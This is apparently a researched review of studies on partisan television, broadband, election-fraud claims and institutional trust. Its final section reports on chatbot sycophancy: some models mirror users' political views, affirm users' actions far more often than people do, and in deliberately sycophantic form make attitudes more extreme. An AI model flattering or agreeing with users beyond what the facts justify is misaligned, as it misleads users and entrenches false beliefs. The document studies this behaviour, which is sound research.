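Three days after the payments ended, the paid group was 7 points more likely than the control group to support voting by mail and 6 points less likely to believe that Joe Biden would end police funding, according to Yale Alumni Magazine. In an interview for Picot's *Priority Theme Spotlight*, Broockman and Kalla said that ratings of Donald Trump fell by 3 points on a feeling thermometer. But participants didn't change their party or how they voted, didn't trust Biden more, and largely kept their opinions on climate change, race and policing.

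Broockman and Kalla attribute the changes to what they call partisan coverage filtering, in which a network leaves out stories that hurt its own side. During the experiment, Fox said little about how much higher infection rates were in the United States than in other countries. CNN gave much less attention than Fox to Trump's success in getting Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates to normalize relations with Israel. An echo chamber can therefore lead its members to one-sided conclusions by omission, even if they reason well about everything they hear.

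Bail and colleagues found a backlash on Twitter, which could have come from paying unwilling people or from using opinion leaders instead of news outlets. Broockman and Kalla also paid strong conservatives, for far more exposure, and their participants became more moderate. This makes it more likely that the type of source matters.

Two months later, most participants had gone back to Fox and most of the differences had disappeared, though Kalla calls the later data inconclusive. Broockman and Kalla interpret this as a sign that Fox continually replenishes its viewers' beliefs. If so, opinions depend mostly on what people have watched recently, and a one-month trial might capture much of the effect that a viewing habit has while it continues. But most messages lose their effect within weeks, so the changes might have faded even if the participants had never watched Fox again. A third group,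 paid to avoid both channels afterwards, could have distinguished between the two explanations.

The experiment also can't separate the effect of adding CNN from the effect of watching less Fox, because participants did both.

### Broadband and hostility

Lelkes, Sood and Iyengar (2017), in *The Hostile Audience*, used a similar approach to study the internet. American states have different right-of-way rules for how companies may lay cables along public land. These rules affect the cost of building a network, and therefore how many people can get broadband, but they were not written to change how people feel about the opposing party.

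Lelkes and colleagues combined state right-of-way rules, which affect the cost of building broadband networks, with county data on broadband and large surveys from 2004 and 2008. They found that broadband access increased partisan hostility in both years, by about the same amount among people with little interest in politics as among people with a lot. Broadband also led partisans to consume more partisan media, which Lelkes and colleagues consider a likely cause of the hostility.

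The design assumes that right-of-way rules affect hostility only through broadband. That could be wrong if, for example, states with looser rules also had more combative politics for other reasons. There are also only fifty states, so a large survey provides fewer independent comparisons than its number of respondents suggests.

Even if the estimate is right, it can't show which feature of the internet was responsible, because broadband gave people news sites, blogs, forums, video and email together. Social media was still in its early years, so the result is poor evidence about today's feeds. The result also fits selective exposure at least as well as it fits a filter bubble. The Fox studies have the same problem, since a town that got the channel got its hosts, tone and choice of stories together. Still, studies of this kind can detect large effects over many years, which no platform trial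 can do.

### The people least online polarized fastest

*Social Media and Political Polarization* (Gentzkow 2018) summarizes a study by Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro, which found that polarization grew most among the people who use the internet least. We would expect the reverse if the internet were the main cause of growing polarization. The study's index combines nine measures of polarization from the ANES and equals 1 for the whole population in 1996.

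| | Aged 18–39 | Aged 75 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Used social media in 2012 | 80% | Under 20% |
| Rise in polarization index, 1996–2012 | 0.05 | 0.38 |

The index also rose almost as quickly in the decades before the internet as after it. In 2013, Americans spent only 8% of their news time on digital media, compared with 41% on television. Older people watch more cable news, so Martin and Yurukoglu see the age pattern as consistent with a moderate effect of cable.

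Studies of voting have found similar results. According to *A note on internet use and the 2016 U.S. presidential election outcome*, Trump if anything did better than the previous trend among the groups least active online.

This is consistent with the broadband result, because the internet can increase hostility without being the main reason it is rising. Suppose that using the internet adds 2 points to a person's thermometer gap, and that other causes add 2 points among the young and 10 among the old. If 80% of the young and 20% of the old are online, the average gap grows by 3.6 points among the young and 10.4 among the old, almost three times as much, even though the internet polarizes everyone who uses it.

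Gentzkow also mentions that young people who became more partisan online might influence their grandparents, or help elect more partisan politicians whom everyone then sees on television. The age comparison would miss these spillovers, just as platform trials miss the effects of changing everyone's feed. He considers the evidence strong only against the simplest version of the theory, in which the internet polarizes its users and this explains most of the trend. The data also end in 2012, and many older people have joined social media since.

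Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro measured affective polarization in 12 rich democracies over about four decades. It rose fastest in the United States, rose more slowly in five other countries and fell in six, including Germany, Norway and Sweden. People in those three countries also use the internet heavily, so internet access alone can't explain the American trend. It could still have raised polarization in those countries while other changes lowered it more, or its effect could depend on a country's parties and media. Survey questions about parties also differ between countries, so small differences between trends are unreliable.

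In the wider literature, the causal studies covered by *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* found that both internet use and social media use increased polarization in established democracies. These findings are easier to reconcile with the age and country patterns if the effects are real but modest.

### Partisan sorting, politicians and the economy

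Something other than the internet must therefore explain much of the rise in hostility. One possible cause is partisan sorting, which leads to hostility in Törnberg's theory. Gentzkow reports that Americans' views on issues such as abortion and redistribution have stayed fairly stable, with most people somewhere in the middle. But conservative Democrats and liberal Republicans have become rarer.

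Sorting can widen the gap between the parties without changing anyone's opinions. Suppose a country has 50 conservatives, who score +1, and 50 liberals, who score −1. At first, the conservative party has 30 conservatives and 20 liberals, and the liberal party has 30 liberals and 20 conservatives, so the parties' averages are +0.2 and −0.2. Then 15 liberals in the conservative party and 15 conservatives in the liberal party switch parties. The averages become +0.8 and −0.8, which quadruples the gap.

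On Martin and Yurukoglu's measure, polarization in the House of Representatives rose more than ten times as fast as among ordinary Americans between 1996 and 2014. They conclude that cable news could explain the modest increase among the public. Voters may also be responding partly to politicians who have become more extreme and more hostile.

Economic change is another possible cause, but income inequality, like internet access, rose in Germany and Sweden, where affective polarization fell. Inequality might increase polarization more in a country with only two large parties, where voters who feel left behind have one obvious opponent to blame.

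These causes can also work through the media. Broockman told Lempinen that a Republican politician knows that about a quarter of Republican voters watch at least eight hours of Fox a month, so appearing on Fox may be worth more than getting into the local paper. That gives the politician a reason to say what Fox's audience likes, and voters who never watch the channel will hear it too. If this happens often, some of the effect of partisan television would show up in the data as an effect of elite rhetoric.

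## Whether false narratives lower trust in institutions

Politicians have an incentive to tell partisan audiences what they like to hear, which is sometimes a falsehood about a public institution. False claims of election fraud are the best-studied example. Donald Trump and other Republicans have repeatedly alleged widespread voter fraud without credible evidence. Researchers can show these claims to randomly chosen people and then ask how much they trust elections.

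### Experiments with fraud claims

Berlinski, Doyle and colleagues (2021), in *The Effects of Unsubstantiated Claims of Voter Fraud on Confidence in Elections*, surveyed 4,283 Americans just after the 2018 midterm elections. One group read nonpolitical tweets. The others read either four real tweets alleging fraud from Trump and other prominent Republicans, those four plus four more, or those four followed by four corrections from the Associated Press, PBS NewsHour and the *New York Times*. The researchers then combined everyone's answers to seven questions about the election, such as whether officials had counted the ballots fairly, into one measure of confidence.

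The table gives the change in confidence, in SD, compared with people who read the non-political tweets.

| Tweets shown | Everyone | Republicans | People who approved of Trump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four fraud claims | −0.15 | −0.18 | −0.21 |
| Eight fraud claims | −0.17 | −0.27 | −0.34 |
| Four fraud claims and four corrections | −0.09 | −0.18 | −0.19 |

Democrats' confidence did not fall significantly after four or eight fraud claims. Republicans' confidence fell by 0.27 SD, which is large for eight tweets, but the researchers measured it in the same survey, so they can't say how long the effect lasted.

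The damage was also fairly specific. The tweets did not question whether ballots were safe from tampering, and people's confidence on that point did not change. Support for democracy as a system of government hardly changed either.

Clayton, Davis and colleagues ran a longer experiment in October 2020, just before the presidential election, and reported it in *Elite rhetoric can undermine democratic norms* (2021). The 2,151 participants read 20 of Trump's tweets in a survey, and those who returned a few days later read another 20. For a third of participants, half the tweets in each batch attacked the integrity of elections. The comparison group read only tweets that other people had judged normal for a president.

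The attack tweets changed trust in elections by an average of only −0.001 SD because their effects on two groups cancelled out. Trust fell by 0.24 SD among people who approved of Trump, about 32% of the sample, and rose by 0.11 SD among people who disapproved of him (0.32 × (−0.24) + 0.68 × 0.11 ≈ 0). The tweets therefore widened the gap in trust between the two groups by 0.35 SD.

Trump's approvers also became more likely to think that elections were rigged against them, by an average of 0.24 points on a six-point scale. Support for political violence did not measurably change in either group, but Clayton and colleagues caution that a survey of this size would miss a small number of extremists who could still act together. They recruited frequent internet users, many of whom had probably heard Trump's claims before, so the tweets may have affected them less than a first exposure would have.

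Not every attack on an institution fits this pattern. PsyPost's *Donald Trump's tweets attacking the media, Congress and the courts often backfired* describes a 2019 experiment in which such tweets did not further weaken Republicans' commitment to democracy, while Democrats became more attached to democratic norms. Miguel Carreras, one of the researchers, thinks Trump had probably already changed Republicans' attitudes by then.

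### Whether corrections repair the damage

Among all participants in the 2018 experiment, the corrections seem to have undone 0.055 of the 0.147 SD fall in confidence, or a little over a third. This could be due to chance, and the study was too small to detect a partial recovery reliably. Among Republicans, the corrections recovered only 0.008 SD.

Mainstream news organisations, which many Republicans distrust, wrote the corrections. Berlinski and colleagues suggest that conservative outlets or Republican officials might be more convincing, but note that Republicans might turn against a Republican who contradicted the party.

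However, people do seem to accept factual corrections. In January 2021, Lavigne, Fogarty and colleagues, in *Outlet- and Topic-Level Selective Avoidance Limit the Reach of Content*, gave about half of 3,847 Americans a shortened Associated Press article that debunked five of Trump's claims. Belief in false statements about the election fell by 0.18 SD, and belief in true ones rose by 0.16 SD. These changes did not differ measurably between Trump's supporters and everyone else.

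The two results are compatible because someone can accept that thousands of dead people did not vote and still suspect the officials who counted the ballots. An article that explains the evidence may also work better than a few tweets.

### The effect of losing

People tend to trust elections less when their side loses and more when it wins, even without false claims. The rise in trust among winners is called the winner effect. To work out how much false claims lowered trust after 2020, we need to subtract the effect of losing.

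The Pew Research Center asked Americans in November 2020 and November 2024 whether officials had run the election well. The table combines results from Fortune's *Americans sharply divided on election integrity, Trump's conduct* (2020) and Pew's *Voters Broadly Positive About How Elections Were Conducted* (2024).

| Election | Winner's supporters | Loser's supporters | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 94% (Biden) | 21% (Trump) | 73 points |
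| 2024 | 93% (Trump) | 84% (Harris) | 9 points |

In 2024 Kamala Harris conceded promptly, and Democratic leaders defended the count. If the 9-point gap shows roughly the effect of losing in that situation, another 64 points of the 2020 gap need a different explanation, and the obvious one is the losing candidate's false claims.

But the two elections also differed in other ways. Far more people voted by mail in 2020, and mail ballots take longer to count, which gave suspicious voters more reason for doubt. Republicans might also react worse to losing than Democrats do. The 64 points are therefore a rough upper limit on the effect of the false claims.

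In *Contingent Confidence*, Clinton (2025) used surveys of 54,000 voters to follow the 2024 election almost day by day. When the television networks projected that Trump had won, the share of Republicans who thought the votes had probably been counted accurately jumped from about 25% to 56%. Among Democrats it fell from about 75% to 63%. Opinions usually change gradually when people take their cue from party leaders, so the speed suggests that people were reacting to the result itself. Clinton notes that he can't fully separate the effect of the result from the effect of what leaders said about it.

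Republican leaders had spent months warning of fraud before the 2024 election, but general suspicion faded when Trump won, so a victory can evidently restore trust that false claims have damaged. The restored trust was shallow, though. Good Authority's *Many Trump supporters now think U.S. elections are fair* found that only 11% of Trump's supporters strongly agreed after the election that American elections are fair, compared with 37% of Harris's. A specific claim behind the suspicion also persisted, as Pew Research Center found that 55% of Trump's voters still had little or no confidence that ineligible people had been kept from voting.

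People who tell a survey that an election was fraudulent might be showing support for their party rather than stating a belief. Graham and Yair (2024), in *Expressive Responding and Belief in 2020 Election Fraud*, tested this by urging people to be honest, letting them express related feelings in other answers, and offering them bets on predictions that would pay off only if their beliefs were right. Nearly everyone who said that fraud had decided the 2020 election seemed to believe it. About half were confident, and the rest found the claim plausible without being deeply convinced. This second group may help explain how quickly people's answers can change when their party wins.

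### Hostility as a cause of distrust

Clinton also interviewed 6,000 voters before and after the 2024 election. People with a wider gap between their feelings about the two parties (affective polarization) were more likely to change their minds about the vote count. Each additional standard deviation of affective polarization was associated with a net shift of about 6 percentage points towards confidence in the count among Republicans and about 5 points away from it among Democrats.

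Affective polarization might therefore lower trust in institutions without any falsehood. Someone who thinks the other party is dangerous may find it easier to doubt the vote count than to accept that most voters chose that party. The effect is modest, and the comparison is correlational, so some other trait of very partisan people could explain it. But if hostility does lower trust, and echo chambers increase hostility, they could damage trust in elections without spreading falsehoods.

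### Who is in power

Trust in government also depends on which party controls it. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans several times whether officials would run the next November election fairly and accurately.

| | April 2020 (Trump president) | August 2022 (Biden president) | July 2024 (Biden president) | July 2026 (Trump president) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans and leaners | 75% | 46% | 47% | 55% |
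| Democrats and leaners | 46% | 81% | 77% | 58% |

In the first three surveys, the president's party was much more confident. By July 2026 Republicans again had a president from their party, but had regained only 8 of the 28 points they lost between 2020 and 2024. This fits the theory that the fraud claims did lasting damage but doesn't prove it, because the 2020 question was about a presidential election and the 2026 question was about midterms, in which the president's party often loses seats.

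Democrats' confidence fell for a different reason. AP's *Democrats' faith in election results is falling but exceeds Republicans'* (2026) reports that an overwhelming majority of Democratic voters saw presidential attempts to influence elections as a major problem. Trump had tried to change voting rules through executive action and lawsuits. Falling trust is sometimes a reasonable response to politicians' actions rather than a sign that people believe something false.

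The winner effect appeared again in the 2026 midterms, this time among Democrats. States United Democracy Center's *Survey* questioned the same 1,222 people just before and just after the vote, so changes in the results can't be due to a different mix of respondents. The share of Democrats who were completely or fairly confident that American elections are free, fair and secure rose from 56% to 73%. Among Republicans, the share with little or no confidence rose from 34% to 39%.

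### Do distrustful people seek out false stories?

People who read fake news tend to trust the mainstream media less. Fake news might lower their trust, or distrust might lead them to look for alternatives, and a single survey can't distinguish these explanations.

Ognyanova, Lazer and colleagues (2020), in *Misinformation in action*, surveyed people before and after the 2018 midterms and recorded the websites that 227 of them visited in between. Among people who started with the same level of trust, those who visited a fake news site ended up with 5% less trust in the media than those who did not, whatever their politics.

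Their trust in political institutions rose by 4%, and their trust in Congress by 8%. This may be because most of the fake news leaned to the right, and Republicans controlled the White House and both houses of Congress at the time of the election. A conservative who reads that Democrats are harassing a Republican senator may feel better about the people in charge. Strong liberals who visited fake news sites trusted the government less, perhaps because they rejected the stories and disliked the government that the stories favoured. If this explanation is right, right-leaning fake news sites should lower conservatives' trust in government when Democrats are in power.

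Comparing people who start with the same level of trust does not rule out reverse causation, in which falling trust leads people to misinformation. Suppose two people both rate the media 3 out of 5 in October. One has felt that way for years, while the other rated it 4 in the summer and is losing faith. The second person is more likely to look for other sources, and would probably have rated the media lower by November anyway. Ognyanova and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and their sample is small.

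*“Fake news” may have limited effects beyond increasing beliefs in false claims* reports correlational and experimental evidence from 2018. Americans who visited untrustworthy websites had more negative views of the media and more polarized feelings about the parties than other Americans. But when researchers randomly assigned people to read a false article, such as one claiming that the financier George Soros was sponsoring a caravan of migrants, the article increased belief in the claim without measurably changing views of the media or affective polarization. This suggests that much of the correlation comes from distrustful people choosing such sites.

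One article is little exposure compared with a long habit of reading such stories, though. Everyone in the experiment had also received tips on spotting false news beforehand, which may have dulled the article's effect. The article's subject probably matters too, since a false story may mostly damage trust in the institution it accuses. A story about Soros gives readers no direct reason to distrust journalists, while the tweets in the fraud experiments accused the election system itself, and they lowered trust in it.

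Distrust can also make people more vulnerable once they see a false story. *Not Who You Think* (Anspach and Carlson, 2024), an experiment with 1,079 Americans, found that misinformation had the most effect on older people, people with high information literacy and people with little trust in mainstream media. Young people and people with high trust in government often held the same mistaken beliefs without seeing the false story, so it had less room to mislead them. If low trust leads people to false stories and also makes those stories more persuasive, modest distrust could grow, even if each effect is small.

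### Vaccines

The best causal estimate for vaccines comes from Allen, Watts and Rand, who found that sceptical stories on Facebook lowered Americans' intention to get vaccinated. They measured the stories' persuasiveness in survey experiments, so distrustful people seeking out such stories can't explain that part of the result.

But the estimate concerns intentions, so it does not show whether trust in health agencies changed. After reading that a doctor died two weeks after his vaccination, one person might trust the agencies as much as before but worry about side effects. Another might conclude that the agencies were hiding a danger. Both would be less willing to get vaccinated, but only the second would trust the agencies less.

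### Side effects of warnings

Efforts to fight misinformation can also lower trust. Hoes and colleagues (2024) found that fact-checks, warnings and alarm about misinformation can make people doubt accurate news as well as false news.

Warnings about false stories could also reduce trust in accurate reporting, and this could matter more than it seems to because average exposure to fake news sites is low. Suppose 2 people in 100 read a false story and all 100 hear the warning. If it makes each of the 100 slightly less willing to believe accurate reporting, the total harm could outweigh the benefit of protecting the two readers. The balance depends on how much harm the false story would have done. A false claim about a vaccine, for example, could lead to a death.

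Other experiments are more encouraging. Thorson (2024), in *How News Coverage of Misinformation Shapes Perceptions and Trust*, found that coverage of misinformation lowered people's trust in news on social media but raised their trust in print news. She explains that the coverage reminded them of the value of traditional journalistic standards. It had no measurable effect on political trust. A useful warning should shift trust in this way, towards the better source.

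The fact-check that Lavigne and colleagues tested also made people more likely to believe true statements, but those statements were about the election claims the researchers were targeting. The experiment therefore shows that a detailed correction can teach people which facts are right. It doesn't show whether the correction affects their trust in unrelated news. General warnings about falsehoods probably have different side effects from detailed corrections, because people can't tell which stories a general warning applies to.

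### Repetition or a trusted leader

In the experiments on fraud claims, a few messages from politicians lowered their supporters' trust. An echo chamber might lower it further by repeating the claims, surrounding them with approval or keeping rebuttals out.

The evidence on repetition is mixed. In the 2018 experiment, seeing eight fraud tweets instead of four lowered confidence by only another 0.02 SD among all participants, which could easily be chance. Among people who approved of Trump, it lowered confidence by another 0.13 SD, which is harder to attribute to chance. But the four additional tweets contained new messages, so the comparison partly tested the effect of seeing more accusations, not just of seeing the same one again.

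In the 2020 experiment, the effect shrank after the first survey. After the first batch of Trump's tweets, his approvers' belief that elections were rigged was 0.43 points higher than in the comparison group. The difference averaged 0.24 across all three surveys, so it must have averaged about 0.15 in the two later ones, despite a second batch of tweets. One possible reason is that the comparison group was hearing similar claims in the news by then.

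Most people who believed in election fraud did so without regularly reading articles about it. Lavigne and colleagues used a language model to classify the web pages that about 1,500 Americans visited around the 2020 and 2022 elections. Fewer than half came across any fraud-related content. Most of Trump's supporters saw little of it, yet belief in widespread fraud among his voters remained high into 2022. The data leave out social media and television, so they don't measure how often people heard the claim overall.

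The groups differed more in how many rebuttals they saw. In the 2020 period, Biden's supporters read an average of 14.3 articles that challenged fraud claims with evidence, while Trump's supporters read 3.5. The two groups read similar amounts of news overall. Trump's supporters paid less attention to the subject and chose outlets that challenged the claims less often, but they did not especially avoid the critical articles within an outlet. Since the fact-check worked on them when they read it, an echo chamber may help a false claim survive mainly by leaving out rebuttals, similar to how Fox News and CNN leave out stories that hurt their own side.

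The contrast between 2020 and 2024 suggests that leaders affect trust in elections more than like-minded surroundings do. If like-minded surroundings were enough to destroy that trust, Democrats should have lost trust in the 2024 result, because the typical Democrat on Twitter had followed a more like-minded set of accounts than the typical Republican. Yet a poll reported by KIRO 7 found that 23% of Democrats thought fraud had influenced the 2024 result, compared with 70% of Republicans who thought so about 2020. Both groups' candidates had lost, but only the Republican candidate told his supporters that the other side had stolen the election.

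Leaders also seem to have this influence on people who are not especially hostile. According to *The evolving study of political polarization*, party leaders' messages still sway people's willingness to accept undemocratic actions after an intervention has made them feel warmer towards the other party. Reducing affective polarization might therefore do little to protect trust in elections from a leader who attacks them.

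None of these experiments compared a leader's claim alone with the same claim surrounded by approving posts from ordinary supporters. A researcher could test this by randomly assigning people to see a fraud claim from a politician they trust either alone, with approving replies, or with a rebuttal. If the approving replies lowered trust further, the reinforcement in an echo chamber would itself reduce trust. If only the rebuttal made a difference, the main harm of an echo chamber would be that it keeps rebuttals from the people inside it.

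## Chatbots that agree with the user

A chatbot can reinforce the views of a person who has no like-minded friends and no social media feed. If a user says that an election was stolen, the chatbot might rebut the claim, give a neutral summary or offer more reasons to believe it. The conversation is private, so nobody else is there to object. Researchers use "sycophancy" to mean an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its users more than the facts justify.

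### Why chatbots agree

Developers train chatbots partly on people's judgements. The model writes several answers to a question, raters rank them, and further training makes answers like the top-ranked ones more likely. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) explains that raters tend to prefer answers that agree with the user, so the model learns to agree. Even if raters choose the agreeable answer only 55 times out of 100, it scores higher on average, and training pushes the model towards it.

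Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, reached a similar explanation in its own research. OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because it was too sycophantic. The company promised to rely less on short-term user feedback, according to Free Systems' *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*.

Chatbots' agreement also depends on how the user words a claim. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, gave chatbots the same claims phrased as questions and as statements. Sycophancy was almost absent from replies to questions and 24 percentage points higher in replies to statements. Statements that began "I am convinced" drew the most agreement, so the people most certain of a view may get the most support for it.

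Some chatbots also keep notes from earlier conversations and use them in later ones, so a political remark can affect an answer months later. Timoneda tested whether such remarks affect later answers within a single conversation. He ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six AI systems. The simulated users differed only in their politics, which they revealed through small talk before asking for the system's opinion.

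On abortion, OpenAI's GPT mirrored every user's position, while xAI's Grok accommodated only conservatives. Claude took a position for 35% of strongly conservative users and almost nobody else, but didn't shift towards their views. Google's Gemma refused everyone. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six systems gave every user the same position. All six agreed with the user about whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so they can accommodate people, and their restraint on politics reflects how developers built them.

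### Searching with a chatbot

A chatbot can make a search more one-sided without being sycophantic. Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, asked 115 Americans to research a contested subject, such as whether to forgive student debt. They randomly assigned people to a web search page or to a GPT-4 chatbot that summarized articles, with or without links to its sources. Every version drew on the same 47 documents, split about evenly between the two sides, and they instructed the chatbot to stay neutral.

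The researchers measured the share of each person's queries that sought support for their existing view, minus the share that sought support for the opposite view. This averaged 1.5 percentage points for web search, 15 for the chatbot without links and 16 for the chatbot with them. People made about three and a half queries each, so the gap between the chatbots and web search was roughly half a query per person. In earlier research, people used wordier and more expressive language when they searched by conversation, which may reveal more of their opinions.

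The one-sided queries didn't measurably change opinions, and the essays chatbot users wrote afterwards were no more one-sided than those of web searchers. But when shown two new articles, one from each side, chatbot users agreed with the one on their own side 1.8 to 1.9 points more than the other on a five-point scale, compared with 0.8 points among web searchers. Each group had at most 40 people, and nobody rated articles before the search, so the groups may have differed from the start.

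In a second experiment with 213 people, a chatbot that favoured the user's own side made their queries more one-sided still.

### Does agreement make people more extreme?

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026) describes the designs in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans discussed gun control with a chatbot instructed to validate their views, a chatbot instructed to challenge them, or ordinary GPT-4o. A control group discussed cats and dogs.

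*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that a deliberately sycophantic chatbot, which validated people's views, made their attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and 4.04 points more certain. A chatbot that challenged people's views made their attitudes 2.28 points less extreme. Ordinary GPT-4o did not significantly increase extremity.

The third experiment tested the effects of facts and validation separately. People who talked to the agreeable chatbot ended up more extreme than those who talked to the disagreeable one when the chatbots offered facts, but there was no difference when they offered only validation or disagreement. This favours the explanation that like-minded groups become more extreme because they hear one-sided arguments, rather than because agreement makes them more confident. Validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. Participants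 also saw the agreeable chatbot as unbiased and the disagreeable one as highly biased, which suggests that they wouldn't easily notice if the facts they were given were one-sided.

A larger test found that sycophantic advice brought people's everyday decisions closer together. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave about 1,500 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how much to invest or give away. People first said which way they were leaning, then talked to an ordinary chatbot, a more sycophantic one or no chatbot before deciding.

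The ordinary chatbot mostly raised considerations that supported the user's leaning (62% of them), yet talking to it narrowed the gap between people leaning in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations compared with no conversation. The more sycophantic chatbot narrowed the gap less, but didn't widen it. Most of the 249 researchers who predicted the result (82%) had expected the gap to widen.

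This can happen because people's own reasoning is often more one-sided than the chatbot's. Suppose someone knows four arguments for her leaning and one against, so 80% are in favour. A chatbot gives her eight new arguments, five for and three against. She now knows nine for and four against, so the share in favour falls to 69%.

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users also expect chatbots to agree and discount their agreement. Users who don't discount it can be badly misled. Suppose someone thinks an idea has a 50% chance of being true and that the chatbot is twice as likely to agree with a true idea as a false one. If it agrees three times and she treats each reply as new evidence, her confidence rises to 67%, 80% and then 89%. But if the chatbot would have agreed whether or not the idea was true, she has learned nothing. United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes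 a formal model in which even a perfectly rational user can become more and more certain of something false. The model shows that this is possible but does not show how common it is.

The decisions Conlon and Schwardmann studied mostly weren't partisan, and people may be less open to new considerations about abortion than about an investment. But ordinary GPT-4o didn't make people more extreme on gun control either. The two studies suggest that the usual level of sycophancy does little to make people more extreme, but that a much higher level could do so in politics.

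Whether companies will raise that level depends partly on what users want. Rathje and colleagues found that people preferred agreeable chatbots to ones that challenged them. But in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. People seem to like some agreement, but not too much. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the experiment's opening messages to 102 other models and found no trend towards greater sycophancy.

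The evidence on personal quarrels is more worrying. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 leading models affirmed people's actions 49% more often than other people did. According to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, advice from a sycophantic chatbot left people more convinced that they were right and less likely to apologize.

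### Agreement from an ally or an opponent

Chatbots also let researchers vary who agrees with a person, which is hard to do with human volunteers. In Kim, Seckin and colleagues' *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), 1,983 American partisans discussed an issue of their choice with a chatbot that posed as a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with them.

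Compared with people who talked to a chatbot ally that agreed with them, those whose ally disagreed had a 3.1-point smaller gap in warmth between the parties, and those who talked to an opponent that agreed had a 5.3-point smaller gap. The larger difference equals more than nine years of the American trend in that gap. Positions on the issue did not measurably change, and the effects on warmth had disappeared about a month later. Because everyone talked politics with a chatbot, the experiment can't show whether the agreeing ally made people more hostile than no conversation would have.

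### Arguing people out of conspiracy theories

In the last section, an echo chamber seemed to protect false claims mainly by leaving out rebuttals. A chatbot can supply a rebuttal tailored to a person's reasons for believing a claim. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that conversations of this kind with a chatbot lowered belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and that the effect lasted at least two months.

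Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, then varied the conversation to find out why it worked. Each of the 2,193 participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it, rated their belief from 0 to 100, talked to the AI and rated their belief again. The first ratings averaged just over 80.

| Experiment | What the AI did | Average fall in belief (points) |
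|---|---|---|
| 1 | Argued against the theory with evidence | 10.9 |
| 1 | Did the same in about half as many words | 13.8 |
| 1 | Did the same after people learned that it would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| 1 | Had instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| 1 | Tried to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |
| 2 | Argued against the theory with evidence | 14.6 |
| 2 | Sent one tailored message | 11.8 |
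| 2 | Discussed an unrelated subject | 1.4 |

Removing the facts was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. The first experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points between versions, so it may have missed smaller ones. Still, the result fits Rathje and colleagues' finding. Facts made people more extreme when the chatbot chose them to support a view, and less convinced when it chose them to rebut one.

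Most believers still believed their theory after the conversation. In the second experiment, 23% of those who had leaned towards their theory leaned against it after the full conversation, compared with 1.5% in the control group.

Participants also said how many of their friends and family shared the belief, a rough measure of whether they lived in an echo chamber. Among the quarter who reported the most agreement, the conversation lowered belief by 7.3 points more than the unrelated chat did, compared with about 13 points among all participants. The effect looks weaker in this group, but the difference could be due to chance.

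These conversations also differ from ordinary use because the researchers told the AI to argue against the belief. A believer using a chatbot at home may say that he is convinced, and the British tests suggest that chatbots agree more with users who say so.

### Partisans choosing different chatbots

In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) propose that chatbots could split along party lines without anyone intending it. If Democrats and Republicans choose different chatbots, and each company trains its chatbot on its own users' ratings, the chatbots would drift towards their users' politics and attract more users who share them. This resembles the recommender feedback loop, except that users' reactions change what the chatbot writes rather than which posts a feed shows.

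| Step | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Partisans choose different chatbots | Observed: 1,884 Americans chose among four AI systems | Republicans were likelier to choose Grok and Democrats Claude; 71% returned to a system they had preferred before |
| Partisan feedback changes a model | Real models, but simulated users | Paired models gave different answers to 12–41% of new questions |
| Changed models attract more partisan users | Simulated only | Differences grew under some settings and shrank under others |

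The evidence that people choose chatbots along political lines comes from an experiment, not from records of what they use at home. The partisan gap in choices was 10.3 percentage points in the first task and 19.9 in a later one that paid people for accuracy. People may also have returned to the same system because they thought it was better or knew the brand.

The researchers trained two copies of each of three open models, one with simulated users who were 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and the other with the reverse mix. In every run, the copies' answers to 160 survey questions not used in training diverged in the expected political direction.

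Real audiences are probably much less lopsided than 90–10. With two chatbots and equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, a 19.9-point gap would give each chatbot an audience split about 60 to 40. The majority would outnumber the minority by 20 points instead of 80, so feedback would pull the model about a quarter as hard. With gentler training, two of the models diverged on fewer than 4% of questions even with the 90–10 split.

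The simulation combined the steps, with 5,000 users and four chatbots over 100 rounds. In each round of the main version, a chatbot moved 5% of the way towards its users' average opinion and 1% of the way back towards neutral. These pulls balance when the chatbot is five-sixths of the way from neutral to its users' average opinion, so it never becomes more extreme than that average. Users' own opinions stay fixed, so the simulation can show chatbots moving apart but not people becoming more extreme.

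Companies disclose little about how they use feedback, so nobody outside them knows whether the loop is operating. They could also prevent much of its effect. In a test on a small model, the two copies diverged on 32% of questions, but on 4% when both were trained on feedback from the whole population.

A company could instead serve everyone with one chatbot that adapts its answers to each user. When Törnberg and colleagues trained three models on feedback labelled by party, one of them answered Democrats and Republicans differently on about a fifth of questions.

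### Conversations compared with feeds

Feeds can show only what people have posted, while a chatbot can write new arguments for any opinion. It could therefore reinforce views that are too rare to fill a feed. But the experiments don't yet show that chatbots affect political opinions in a different way from other media. One-sided facts accounted for most of the effect in Rathje and colleagues' experiment, as they seem to on partisan television.

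Chatbots are easier to study than feeds in one respect. Each conversation involves only one person, so there is less influence between friends for a trial to miss. A trial would still miss any change in the chatbot itself as a company retrains it on data from millions of users.

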